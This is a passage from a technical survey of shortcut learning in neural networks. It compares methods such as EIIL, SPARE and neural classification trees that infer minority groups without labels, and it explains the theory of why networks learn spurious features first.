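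The Waterbirds result is harder to interpret because Li and colleagues learn the rescaling on the validation set, where each bird type appears equally often on land and water. The method needs no group labels there, but that set has a much larger proportion of minority images than the training set. If the centroids also come from the validation set, ρ is 0.5 and the theorem's condition cannot hold for any B.

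### Early outputs and heatmaps

SPARE, the method of Yang and Dziugaite, clusters a network's outputs in the first epochs instead of its features at the end of training. They prove that early outputs separate examples by their spurious features. If a spurious feature also has a low enough ratio of noise to signal, it almost entirely determines the output for most examples. SPARE therefore depends directly on the early-learning assumption, and someone still has to choose the epoch at which to cluster.

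As in TAB, the method then sets the sampling weights from the cluster sizes, so nobody has to choose the weights by hand. Yang and Dziugaite report up to 21.1% higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods, with training up to 12 times faster.

ExMap (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) clusters heatmaps that show how much each part of an image contributed to a trained network's prediction. According to Garg and colleagues, it relies on heatmaps differing between predictions based on the shortcut and those based on the core feature. This is plausible for Waterbirds, where the bird and the background occupy different pixels, but less so for coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels. For a similar reason, Garg and colleagues left such digits out of a heatmap analysis of their own method.

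### Searching for the partition that a model handles worst

Clustering finds examples that resemble each other, whether or not the resemblance has anything to do with a shortcut. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, search instead for the partition on which a biased model behaves most inconsistently. Their method, EIIL, builds on *invariant learning*, which trains on data from several *environments*, such as different hospitals. It looks for features whose relationship to the label is the same in all of them. A representation Φ is invariant if

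E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂]

for every value h and every pair of environments. Invariant learning normally requires someone to supply the environments. EIIL infers them:

1. Train a *reference model*, usually with ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each training example i a probability qᵢ of belonging to the first environment and 1 − qᵢ of belonging to the second. Adjust these probabilities to make the reference model violate invariance as much as possible.
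3. Draw an environment for each example from these probabilities. Train a new model on the two environments with group DRO or with *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which adds a penalty for violating invariance.

Step 2 uses the IRM penalty in reverse, maximising it instead of minimising it. For each environment e, the penalty is the size of

d/dw [(1/n) Σ qᵢ(e) ℓ(w · Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ)] at w = 1

where qᵢ(e) is the probability that example i belongs to e, and w multiplies all of the model's outputs. The derivative is zero if making the model slightly more or less confident would not reduce its loss in that environment.

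Suppose the two classes are equally common, ρ is 0.95, and the reference model uses only the background. It then gives a probability of 0.95 to whichever class the background indicates. With the cross-entropy loss, each majority example contributes −0.147 to the sum, because more confidence would lower its loss, and each minority example contributes +2.797. These contributions cancel over the whole training set, since 0.95 × 0.147 = 0.05 × 2.797 = 0.14, and nearly cancel within any random half of it. If all the majority examples are in one environment and all the minority examples are in the other, the contributions no longer cancel, and the penalty reaches its maximum of 0.14 in each.

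Creager and colleagues prove a related result about the invariance condition. Let z be the label that the shortcut indicates, and put the examples with y = z in one environment and those with y ≠ z in the other. Examples with z = 1 then all have label 1 in the first environment and label 0 in the second, and the reverse holds for z = 0. For a model that uses only z, the two sides of the invariance condition therefore differ by 1 everywhere, the largest possible difference. A model that ignores z satisfies the condition, so training on these environments favours the core feature.

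The proof shows that the split between agreement and disagreement is one of the best partitions, but not the only one. Separating the two classes also produces a difference of 1, because every label is then 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, regardless of the shortcut's value. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that there are several optima. The penalty in step 2, however, distinguishes between these two partitions. In the example above, the penalty is zero when the classes are separated, because each class contains majority and minority examples whose contributions cancel.

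For two classes, an example's contribution is negative if the reference model classifies it correctly and positive if it doesn't. The partition with the highest penalty therefore separates the model's correct predictions from its mistakes, much as Just Train Twice does. This means the reference model, like the identification model in Just Train Twice, must stop training before it fits every example. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues got better results from a reference model trained for one epoch than from models trained for longer.

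Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 60.3% with ERM to 78.7% with EIIL, compared with 84.6% for group DRO. On CivilComments it rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, but tuning had selected a reference model that gave every comment the same label. That model misclassified all the comments in the other class and no others, so EIIL had balanced the classes without finding a shortcut.

The clearest test used coloured digits, and the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Creager and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels, which made colour a better predictor than shape in the training data. At test time, colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time. ERM scored 13.8%, IRM with the dataset's own two environments scored 65.5%, and EIIL scored 68.4%. A model that used only shape could score at most 75%. EIIL probably beat IRM because colour agreed with the label for 80% of the digits in one supplied environment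 and 90% in the other, a difference of only 0.1 in the invariance condition.

GEORGE scored 12.8% on the same digits, no better than ERM. Creager and colleagues suspect that the flipped labels are the cause, because GEORGE only looks for groups within a class. Colour alone doesn't seem to explain the failure, since on another set of coloured digits, with five classes and ρ = 0.995, Garg and colleagues quote a worst-group accuracy of 76.4% for GEORGE and 0.0% for ERM.

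EIIL needs a reference model that has learned the shortcut. When Creager and colleagues flipped fewer than 10% of the labels, shape predicted the labels better than colour did, so ERM learned shape and did well, but EIIL failed. With a reference model hand-coded to use only colour, EIIL worked at every noise level. The proof suggests that if the reference model uses the core feature, EIIL finds the partition that makes this feature look unreliable, and the final model learns to avoid it. EIIL can therefore harm a classifier that did not rely on the shortcut.

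An ablation on census records measures the separate effects of the partition and the IRM penalty. The task was to predict income, and Creager and colleagues resampled the data so that the correlations of race and sex with income were reversed between the training and test sets. EIIL scored 79.8%. Giving the two inferred environments equal weight, without the penalty, scored 69.2%. Using the penalty with random environments scored 17.6%. Both the partition and the penalty helped, but the penalty helped only when the partition was meaningful.

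### Keeping the partition in the model

After the methods above have trained their final classifier, they discard the pseudo-groups. The *neural classification trees* of Garg and colleagues keep them as part of the model:

1. Train a network with one output per class.
2. Split each class into an "easy" branch, for examples that the network classifies correctly, and a "hard" branch for the rest.
3. Give each branch its own output and train the network to predict the branch as well as the class. Hard branches get an extra nonlinear layer.
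4. Repeat the split if it helps, up to three rounds of training in total.

The model assigns a new image to the branch with the highest output, which gives both a class and a pseudo-group. The method uses the lowest validation accuracy among the pseudo-groups to determine when to stop splitting, so it needs no group labels.

Garg and colleagues argue that separate classifiers for each group can do better than any single classifier. In a Gaussian example where the shortcut is twice as strong as the core feature, a single classifier for both groups has a worst-group error of at least 15.9%. Using one classifier per group lowers this to 1.3%, because the minority group's classifier can use the shortcut in reverse. The 1.3% figure assumes that every example goes to the right classifier, but a tree has to predict which one that is from the image.

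Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the split relies on the network's first mistakes falling mainly on the minority. On Waterbirds, the hard branches captured 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land. These rates don't show what share of each branch comes from the minority. On CelebA, the hard blond branch captured 73% of the blond men, while the easy one kept 74% of the blond women. The training set has more than 16 blond women for every blond man, so if the same rates held there, the hard branch could contain up to about 5,900 women and only about 1,000 men.

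Worst-group accuracy was nevertheless 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, far above the 76.2% and 53.7% that Garg and colleagues quote for GEORGE. The quoted scores for ExMap are 92.5% and 84.4%. On digits with 8 as the rare group, the tree reached 93.7%, about the same as the 93.9% quoted for ERM.

### Comparisons under matched conditions

Quoted scores can mislead because the set-ups differ. For example, Garg and colleagues list EIIL at 87.3% on Waterbirds, almost nine points above its original result. They ran several methods themselves, with the same tuning budget as the trees, but only on ISIC and the digits with few 8s. On the ISIC biopsy group, the areas under the ROC curve for ExMap, EIIL and the trees were within 0.003 of each other (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). On the digits, ExMap scored 96.7%, EIIL 94.0% and the trees 93.7%.

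A comparison by Kim and colleagues from October 2026 shows clearer differences between the clustering methods. They used five tabular datasets, with tasks such as predicting a person's income, whether a bank's client will accept an offer, and how long a taxi ride will take. GEORGE, pseudo-attributes and SPARE all trained the same kind of small network, and none had group labels for training or tuning. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over several ways of defining the groups. Only group DRO used the true groups.

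| Method | Adult | Bank | Default | Shoppers | Taxi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 45.3% | 42.0% | 28.5% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 44.7% |
| Pseudo-attributes | 54.3% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 50.2% | 50.2% | 52.1% |
| SPARE | 46.6% | 57.5% | 34.7% | 69.7% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| GEORGE | 60.2% | 73.3% | 56.6% | 71.6% | 52.8% | 62.9% |
| Group DRO | 73.9% | 75.5% | 61.8% | 76.3% | 71.5% | 71.8% |

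GEORGE closed about two thirds of the average gap between ERM and group DRO, but all three clustering methods did worse than ERM on the taxi data. The ranking also changed on another set of income records, from three US states, where SPARE averaged 67.3%, GEORGE 64.7%, ERM 63.7% and pseudo-attributes 57.2%. EIIL averaged 38.8% on the five datasets, below ERM, but Kim and colleagues took that figure from an earlier paper.

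GEORGE was very sensitive to the number of clusters. In a separate test on the five datasets, its average score was 63.8% with two clusters per class, 44.0% with four and 44.5% with eight, so a poor choice could cancel the whole gain. The clustering algorithm also mattered. Replacing k-means with a Gaussian mixture raised GEORGE's score on the taxi data from 52.8% to 72.0% but lowered it on the bank data from 73.3% to 59.0%.

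Kim and colleagues' own method applies the same procedure to a *tabular foundation model*, a network pretrained on many tables that can classify new records by comparing them with labelled examples. They cluster the pretrained model's features within each class, then use group DRO to adjust 0.016% of its parameters. Average worst-group accuracy on the five datasets rose from 47.9% to 72.6%, close to the 73.7% they got with the true groups. As with BiT on CelebA, features from a model pretrained on other data produced useful groups. But the classifier also differed from GEORGE's, so the lead over GEORGE may not come from the clusters.

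When Kim and colleagues trained on income records from Massachusetts and tested on records from Michigan, adjusting with the estimated groups lowered worst-group accuracy from 71.9% to 66.4%. They suspect that the clusters did not match the groups used for evaluation, because accuracy recovered when they supplied the true groups.

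## Why would a network learn the shortcut first?

Most of the methods described so far work only if a network learns the shortcut before the core feature. The usual explanation for this order is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simpler predictive features first. The water behind a bird is presumably simpler to recognise than the bird's shape, so the network learns it first.

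This explanation needs a definition of "simple", and researchers do not agree on one. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several, including how few straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs, how low the feature's frequency is, and how easily the feature can be read from an untrained network. Theorists mostly avoid the problem by constructing data in which both features have a known difficulty, then working out what gradient descent does with them.

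### Features made of bits

Qiu and colleagues build each input from n bits, each of them +1 or −1. The core feature is the product of c of these bits and always equals the label. The shortcut is the product of s other bits and equals the label with probability ρ. The remaining bits are irrelevant. Such a product, called a *parity*, is hard to learn because knowing all but one of its bits reveals nothing about the result. Longer parities are harder, so c and s set how hard the core feature and the shortcut are to learn, and ρ sets how strongly the two are correlated.

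The analysis starts with a single neuron before any training. If all its weights are 1, it fires when most of the bits are +1, so it computes a majority vote. The gradient changes the neuron's weight on a bit according to how well this vote correlates with the label multiplied by that bit. Multiplying a parity by one of its own bits cancels the bit, which leaves a parity of one bit fewer. Let ξₖ be the correlation between the majority vote and a parity of k bits. Compared with the gradient on an irrelevant bit, the extra gradient then has size

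(ρ − ½) |ξₛ₋₁ − ξₛ₊₁| on each shortcut bit, and

½ |ξ꜀₋₁ − ξ꜀₊₁| on each core bit.

For long inputs, ξₖ shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2), so adding two bits to a parity divides its extra gradient by about n. For a 101-bit input with a 4-bit shortcut, a 10-bit core feature and ρ = 0.95, the shortcut's extra gradient under these formulas is about 6,900 times the core feature's. For a 21-bit input, the ratio is about 18.

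Which feature the network learns first depends on how often the shortcut agrees with the label, as well as on how simple it is. The shortcut's gradient contains the factor ρ − ½, which is half the difference between the share of examples where the shortcut agrees with the label, ρ, and the share where it disagrees. The core feature always agrees, so its factor is ½, and it would have the larger gradient if the two parities had the same length. With 21 bits, an 8-bit shortcut has a larger gradient than a 10-bit core feature only when ρ exceeds about 0.82. Fazla and Hashemi's condition for early mistakes has the same form.

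A larger first gradient doesn't guarantee that the network will learn the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues prove that the network will learn it when c is much larger than s, but their proof assumes that the two layers are trained one after the other, which people don't normally do.

### How the shortcut slows down the core feature

Suppose that one part of the network has learned the shortcut and the rest still outputs about zero. The shortcut is right with probability ρ, so the best prediction from the shortcut alone gives probability ρ to the class that it indicates. The network's output is a log-odds, and its best size is therefore

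log(ρ/(1 − ρ))

At ρ = 0.95 this is log 19, or 2.94. The weight that neutralises the shortcut when reweighting the data is also 19.

How much the network can still learn from the core feature depends on the size of each example's current gradient. With the logistic loss, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label.

1. Without a shortcut, p is ½ for every example at this stage, so the average push is ½.
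2. With the shortcut learned, p is ρ for a majority example, which therefore pushes with strength 1 − ρ. Majority examples make up a fraction ρ of the data and contribute ρ(1 − ρ) in total.
3. For a minority example, p is 1 − ρ and the push is ρ. These examples make up a fraction 1 − ρ of the data and also contribute ρ(1 − ρ).
4. Both groups push towards the core feature. The majority also pushes towards the shortcut and the minority away from it, and because their totals are equal, this part cancels. The core feature is left with a push of 2ρ(1 − ρ).

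Dividing by the ½ in step 1 gives the factor by which the core feature's gradient shrinks:

4ρ(1 − ρ)

The factor is 0.36 at ρ = 0.90, 0.19 at ρ = 0.95, and 0.04 at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 0.95, then, the core feature at first gets about a fifth of the gradient it would have had without the shortcut.

By this point each minority example contributes ρ/(1 − ρ) times as much to the gradient as each majority example, which is 19 times at ρ = 0.95. Ordinary training has therefore reached the balance between groups that reweighting aims for. The training signal for the core feature is balanced but weak, because the network already fits most of the data. The slowdown eases as the core feature starts to contribute to the output.

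Qiu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 neurons on fresh examples at every step and counted the epochs it needed to learn the core feature. The count hardly changed until ρ reached about 0.8, then rose steeply. This roughly agrees with the formula, since 4ρ(1 − ρ) is still 0.64 at ρ = 0.8. Even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature caused a delay. But with unlimited data, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at ρ = 0.99.

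At ρ = 1 the factor is zero. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 test of this case by Shah and colleagues, who trained networks on images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. Each half predicted the label perfectly, yet replacing the photographs did not change any network's predictions. The 2026 paper examines the leading components of the trained networks instead of their predictions, and finds that the networks do learn from the photographs. One possible reason is that the ideal log-odds is infinite at ρ = 1, so a network never reaches it and the harder feature always receives a little gradient.

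### Separating the groups in the first epochs

Yang and colleagues give SPARE, their clustering method, a theory of its own. Each input in their model is the sum of a core vector, a spurious vector and random noise, and the core and spurious vectors are at right angles to each other. They train a two-layer network with the squared loss and use an earlier result that such a network behaves almost like a linear model at first. During this stage, the contributions of both features to the output grow in proportion to the number of training steps. With two equally common classes, the contributions are proportional to

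½ ‖v꜀‖² for the core feature, and

(ρ − ½) ‖vₛ‖² for the shortcut,

where ‖v꜀‖ and ‖vₛ‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. The shortcut's contribution raises the output for the correct class on majority examples and lowers it on minority examples. Yang and colleagues prove that the outputs therefore separate the two groups within each class, apart from a fraction of examples that vanishes as the dimension grows.

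These formulas suggest that clustering outputs works under weaker conditions than collecting mistakes. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and ρ = 0.95. Ignoring noise, the outputs for the correct class are then proportional to 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 for majority examples and 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 for minority examples. The network classifies both groups correctly, so Just Train Twice would have no mistakes to collect, but the outputs still form two clusters. In practice, the gap between the clusters has to be large compared with the noise. Yang and colleagues also include a shortcut of greater magnitude than the core feature among their conditions, but the formulas do not seem to require it.

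A second theorem covers the end of the near-linear stage, when the linear approximation has reached its best fit. It compares the noise-to-signal ratios of the two features, Rₛ for the shortcut and R꜀ for the core feature, where each ratio is the size of the noise in the feature's direction divided by the length of its vector. For a majority example, the core feature then contributes at most about

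√2 Rₛ/R꜀

to an output whose target is +1 or −1. If the shortcut is ten times less noisy, the core feature contributes no more than 0.14. This theorem requires a minority that becomes a vanishing share of the data as the training set grows, whereas the first one does not.

The theory predicts that the separation happens early in training, but not at which epoch. Yang and colleagues clustered at epoch 2 on Waterbirds and epoch 1 on CelebA. They used pretrained networks for both datasets and chose the epochs with the help of group labels on validation data. For a network trained from scratch on nine broad ImageNet categories, they inspected clusters from several epochs and found a shortcut linking green leaves to insects at epoch 8.

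### Following one network through training

The results so far describe single stages of training, and some assume what the network has already learned by then. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow a two-layer network from its random starting weights to the end of training. Each input has d bits, and the label depends on whether the first two differ (exclusive-or, or XOR). Neither bit alone predicts the label. The third bit is the shortcut, which equals the label with probability ρ, and the rest are noise. Both layers train together with the logistic loss, on a fresh batch at every step.

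Training goes through three phases, whose lengths depend on d and the learning rate η:

1. **Phase Ia** lasts about √(log d / d)/η steps. Each neuron's weight on the shortcut bit takes the same sign as the neuron's output weight, so that all neurons use the shortcut in the same direction.
2. **Phase Ib** lasts about log log d/η steps. The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially. Those for the XOR grow exponentially too, but they start far behind. The shortcut bit predicts the label by itself, so it also receives a steady push that does not depend on its current weight, and the corresponding push for the XOR is smaller by a factor of roughly √d.
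3. **Phase II** takes up most of training. The network now fits the majority examples well, so they push less and the shortcut grows more slowly. The XOR grows more slowly still, because its growth rate falls exponentially as the network becomes more confident about the majority.

At the end of Phase Ib, the network's prediction equals the shortcut on almost every input, so it gets nearly all majority examples right and nearly all minority examples wrong. Methods based on early mistakes rely on this pattern. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that Just Train Twice should not stop training its first network before Phase I ends, because the mistakes may not yet correspond to the minority.

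Their main theorem shows that after about log(d)/η steps, with high probability, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority and at most d^(−C) on the minority, where C is a positive constant. As d grows, majority accuracy therefore tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0. Glasgow had earlier proved that a network of this kind learns the XOR from only slightly more than d examples when there is no shortcut. That many examples are not enough when the shortcut is present.

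The theorem requires small starting weights, a small learning rate, a network that is neither too narrow nor too wide, and batches considerably larger than the input dimension d. The most restrictive condition is that the minority share, 1 − ρ, must be much smaller than 1/log d, so it must shrink toward zero as d grows. A fixed minority share of 5% does not meet this condition. With a million input dimensions, for example, 1/log d is about 0.07, and 0.05 is not much smaller.

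However, LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof that the network learns the shortcut first (Phase I) works the same way when the minority share is constant, so it covers realistic values of ρ. They need the vanishing minority only for Phase II, so their proof that the shortcut then keeps the network from learning the XOR doesn't cover those values.

### When the minority share stays constant

In Phase II, the shortcut's weight grows at a rate proportional to

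ρ − ψ(γ)

where γ is the size of the network's output on a typical example and ψ is the sigmoid function, which turns a log-odds into a probability. Growth stops when ψ(γ) = ρ, in other words when the output reaches log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), the same value that Qiu and colleagues derive for the best shortcut-only predictor. If the minority share tends to zero, this limit keeps moving away and the shortcut can go on growing. With a constant share the shortcut stops growing, and the minority examples, which the network still gets wrong, keep pushing towards the XOR.

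LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate how long the XOR then takes to catch up in an idealised version with a single neuron. Write L for log(ρ/(1 − ρ)). The shortcut's weight starts at its resting value, √L, and the XOR's weight starts at some small value w₀ and grows exponentially at the rate 2ρ(1 − ρ)L. The 2ρ(1 − ρ) is the core feature's push from the derivation above, and L is the square of the neuron's output weight. The two weights are equal at time

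τ* = log(√L / w₀) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)L)

where one unit of time is 1/η training steps.

With w₀ = 0.01 and a minority share of 0.05, ρ = 0.95, L = 2.94 and √L = 1.72, so the growth rate is 0.095 × 2.94 = 0.28. The XOR's weight has to grow by a factor of 1.72/0.01 = 172, which gives a crossing time of ln(172)/0.28, or about 18. With a minority share of 0.20, the growth rate is 0.44 and the weight has to grow by a factor of 118, so the crossing time is about 11. At a learning rate of 0.05, these times correspond to roughly 370 and 215 steps.

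| Majority share ρ | Minority share | Log-odds L | Gradient factor 4ρ(1 − ρ) | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 10.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 | 0.36 | 12.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.94 | 0.19 | 18.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.04 | 59.0 |

After the crossing, the neuron classifies minority examples correctly, so its mistakes indicate which examples are in the minority only between the end of Phase I and the crossing. In this model, that window is more than five times as long at ρ = 0.99 as at ρ = 0.80, which may be one reason methods that rely on early mistakes do well on benchmarks with strong shortcuts.

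The crossing times are illustrations more than predictions. The theorem's proof gives only an upper limit on how fast the XOR grows, and the idealised version assumes that growth reaches this limit. It also ties the neuron's output weight to the shortcut's weight, so a weak shortcut keeps the output weight small and slows the XOR's growth. As an odd result, the crossing takes longer at ρ = 0.60 (21 units) than at ρ = 0.95. The calculation also leaves out the time the shortcut needs to reach its resting value.

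Simulations of the full network broadly support this account. With 100 bits and 10 neurons, the XOR stayed suppressed in a run with a minority share of 0.10. With larger shares, the shortcut's weights rose and then fell, several neurons learned the XOR after around 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. The idealised neuron would have crossed after about 250 steps at a share of 0.10, so its times seem too short for the full network.

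### What the network keeps

A network keeps the shortcut even after it learns the core feature. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the neurons split into two groups, one with large weights on the shortcut's bits and one with large weights on the core feature's bits. The neurons that had not picked up the shortcut early in training went on to learn the core feature. A four-layer network split similarly, with the core neurons in each layer drawing mainly on the core neurons in the layer below. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same split in their simulations with a constant minority share.

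Qiu and colleagues offer a reason why the shortcut neurons do not switch to the core feature. If a neuron's weight on each shortcut bit is larger than all its weights on the core bits combined, the gradient on those core bits is zero, so the neuron cannot start to learn the core feature. The proof assumes that the rest of the network already responds to the core feature equally strongly on every input.

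The loss function also favours keeping the shortcut. Suppose the core part of the network contributes γ꜀ to the output for the correct class, and the shortcut part adds γₛ on majority examples and subtracts it on minority examples. The average loss is

−ρ log ψ(γ꜀ + γₛ) − (1 − ρ) log ψ(γ꜀ − γₛ)

For any finite γ꜀, the best γₛ is positive when ρ is above one half, because a little extra confidence on the many majority examples outweighs some lost confidence on the few minority ones. Minimising the formula as γ꜀ grows without limit gives a γₛ that approaches half the log-odds of ρ, which is 1.47 at ρ = 0.95. Qiu and colleagues write that γₛ would fall to zero in this limit, so the incentive to keep the shortcut looks stronger than they suggest. In their experiments, the shortcut faded when ρ was about 0.6 but remained at high ρ, even when they penalised large weights.

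Retraining only the last layer of an image classifier can test whether the earlier layers represent the core feature. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained a network on Waterbirds with ERM and got a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%. They then retrained the last layer on held-out images with equal numbers from each group, and worst-group accuracy rose to 91.1%. The same retraining gave 90.0% for a network first trained with group DRO. The ERM network evidently contained enough information about the birds, but its original last layer gave too much weight to the background.

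Most of this information came from pretraining on ImageNet, not from training on Waterbirds. When Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer without any other training on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was already 88.2%. Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence about whether a network learns the core feature while a shortcut is present. The other datasets are better evidence, because the retrained last layer did better there after the network had trained on the target data. Networks often retain information about the shortcut during training, but not always. The shortcut stayed about as easy to read from the network on Waterbirds, but on CelebA the person's sex became harder to read from many networks.

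### Larger networks and real data

The theorems show that gradient descent can favour a shortcut in two-layer networks for the reasons given, but not that it does so in the networks people use in practice. LaBonte and Muthukumar say that their proof would be difficult to extend to three or more layers. The proof also covers only one shortcut and one core feature, both made of bits.

In experiments on their parity data, Qiu and colleagues found similar learning curves in deeper networks. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, summarises related evidence from larger networks. These networks tend to learn differences between class averages first, then relationships between pairs of inputs, and more complicated patterns only later. Language models likewise learn early which word tends to follow which. The paper adds that networks may favour frequent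 patterns rather than simple ones, and that simple patterns may just happen to be frequent. If so, a simple shortcut that appears in few examples would not necessarily be learned first.

The type of network also matters. Paren trained three-layer networks and small transformers on inputs with five short parities that were each right 60% of the time and one longer parity that was always right. With 8,000 training examples, both types fitted the data almost perfectly, but they generally failed to use the reliable parity once its input had 10 or more bits. Training on fresh examples at every step helped the three-layer networks but often made the transformers worse. The two types also differed in size and training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. It measures which features the networks ended up using, which is related to, but different from, the order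 in which they learned them.

Batch size may also change the outcome. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained a network on coloured digits. It learned the colour quickly, and the digit's shape became dominant later. Smaller batches reduced the network's reliance on colour, while random noise in the images increased it. Their theory assumes that the network already has separate parts for the shortcut and the core feature, and predicts that training on the full dataset at every step mainly strengthens the shortcut part, while training on small batches mainly strengthens the core part. This need not conflict with the XOR theorem, which requires batches so large that their gradients are close to the average over all possible data. But the theorem may overstate the shortcut's advantage in ordinary training, where batches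 are usually much smaller.

The XOR network also never sees the same example twice, so it cannot memorise the minority. A network trained on Waterbirds can, and its early mistakes then disappear even though it has not learned to rely on the bird's shape. The crossing calculated above does not occur in that case, and the window for finding the minority closes because of memorisation instead.

The amount of data may also determine whether the core feature is worth learning. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, made up of a rule and a list of corrections. A simpler rule is shorter but needs more corrections. With two equally common classes, correcting a shortcut that is right 95% of the time takes about 0.29 bits per example, or roughly 1,400 bits for a dataset the size of Waterbirds.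 The core feature is worth learning only if it adds less than that to the length of the rule. When the shortcut is right 99.5% of the time (ρ = 0.995), the corrections take only about 0.05 bits per example, so the dataset must be about six times as large before the core feature is worth learning. Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on partly artificial data moved from shortcuts to complex features in the order the theory predicts.

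The theory assumes random starting weights, but most experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA start from a pretrained network that can already recognise both features to some extent. The gradient calculations for untrained neurons do not predict which feature such a network will begin to use first. Qiu and colleagues found that pretrained networks relied less on the shortcut throughout training than randomly initialised ones, and were less affected by how simple the shortcut was.

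## When does a network not learn the shortcut first?

The theory predicts that the network follows the shortcut early in training if the shortcut is common and much easier to learn than the core feature. Just Train Twice relies on the network learning the shortcut faster, a condition that LaBonte and Muthukumar call "highly nontrivial", and methods from 2026, such as Fazla and Hashemi's, still rely on it. If the two features are about equally hard, the network may learn both at once, and its early mistakes are then weak evidence of which examples are in the minority. Qiu and colleagues built datasets where this happens and tested existing methods on them.

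### Parities and staircases

Finding only some of a parity's bits doesn't help a network predict it. So when the shortcut is a 4-bit parity, the core feature is a 10-bit parity and ρ is 0.9, the network's agreement with the shortcut rises sharply early in training, while its agreement with the core feature stays near zero. During this rise, its mistakes are mostly minority examples.

Unlike a parity, a *staircase* function lets a network improve its predictions by learning only part of the function. It adds up the running products of its bits (x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on) and equals +1 if the sum is at least zero and −1 otherwise. Because x₁ is itself one of the terms in the sum, it predicts the result slightly better than chance. A network can learn x₁ first, then x₁x₂, and improve a little with each step. Qiu and colleagues consider staircases more realistic than parities because simple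 parts help the network learn complicated ones, and because the training curves look more like those on real data.

If both features are staircases, both have an easy first step. In the hardest version, the shortcut has 10 bits, the core feature has 14, ρ is 0.9 and the training set has 60,000 examples. The definitions imply that the first core bit has a correlation of about 0.20 with the label and the first shortcut bit about 0.18, so there is no clear reason for gradient descent to learn the shortcut first. On the staircase data, the network learns both features together, with no period in which it follows only the shortcut. In the earlier parity example with 21-bit inputs, by contrast, the shortcut's first gradient was about 18 times the core feature's.

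The same team built an image version from the Domino dataset, in which each input is two joined images. The usual task is to tell trucks from cars, with a handwritten 0 or 1 as the shortcut. In the harder version, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the shortcut is whether the other photograph shows a truck or a car (ρ = 0.95). The network must now recognise objects in photographs to use either feature.

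### Scoring the inferred groups

Let A be the set of examples that a method assigns to the minority and B the true minority. The two scores are

Jaccard score = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

containment score = |A ∩ B| / |A|

The containment score is the share of selected examples that belong to the minority. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) calls this precision. The Jaccard score also falls when the method misses minority examples. Suppose a method selects 300 Waterbirds images, including 160 of the 240 minority images. Its containment score is 160/300 = 0.53 and its Jaccard score is 160/380 = 0.42. A random selection would have a containment score of about 0.05, the minority share.

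Qiu and colleagues tested every possible stopping epoch for the first network. After each epoch, they used Just Train Twice and SPARE to infer the minority and computed a Jaccard score for the result. Both methods identified the minority well at some epoch on the parity data, coloured digits and Waterbirds. On the hard staircase and hard Domino data, the score stayed below 0.5 at every epoch.

They then upsampled the best inferred minority from any epoch and trained a second network. The table compares its worst-group accuracy with two average accuracies calculated from the correlations in the paper. One is for a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, and the other is for a network whose last layer they retrained on group-balanced data.

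| Dataset | No spurious correlation (average) | Last layer retrained (average) | Inferred minority upsampled (worst group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard staircase | 88% | 81% | 42% |
| Hard Domino | 85% | 78% | 53% |

Upsampling left the worst group at about 50% accuracy, which is chance with two classes. The last-layer retraining results show that the networks had learned a good deal about the core feature. The methods were missing each example's group membership, which last-layer retraining gets from group labels.

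A low Jaccard score does not prove that a method will fail. Just Train Twice's best error set on Waterbirds would have scored at most about 0.35, but the method still worked, partly because it corrected the class imbalance. The hard Domino data has balanced classes, so a method can't benefit from correcting an imbalance there. The hard staircase data may have imbalanced classes, because by the definition above, a staircase with an even number of bits equals +1 whenever the vote is tied. That would make about 69% of the labels +1, and some of the network's mistakes may reflect this imbalance.

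Qiu and colleagues also tried ranking examples by their loss, or by how much two models disagree about them, instead of dividing them into groups. Minority examples tended to rank high. But this method still requires choosing how many examples to select, and these tests used the true size of the minority, which is unknown in practice.

### Are the usual benchmarks too easy?

Qiu and colleagues argue that the common benchmarks are biased towards shortcuts that are much simpler than the core feature. On Waterbirds, coloured digits and the usual Domino images, a network's reliance on the shortcut spikes early in training, as it does on the parity data. If the benchmarks are biased this way, good results on them show little more than that the methods work when the shortcut is very easy to learn.

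One possible reply comes from Li and colleagues, who compare each example's distance to the class centroids. They write that networks favour the stronger feature, so a model becomes biased only when the shortcut is stronger than the core feature. On this view, the hard datasets matter less, because a shortcut the network does not learn first does little harm.

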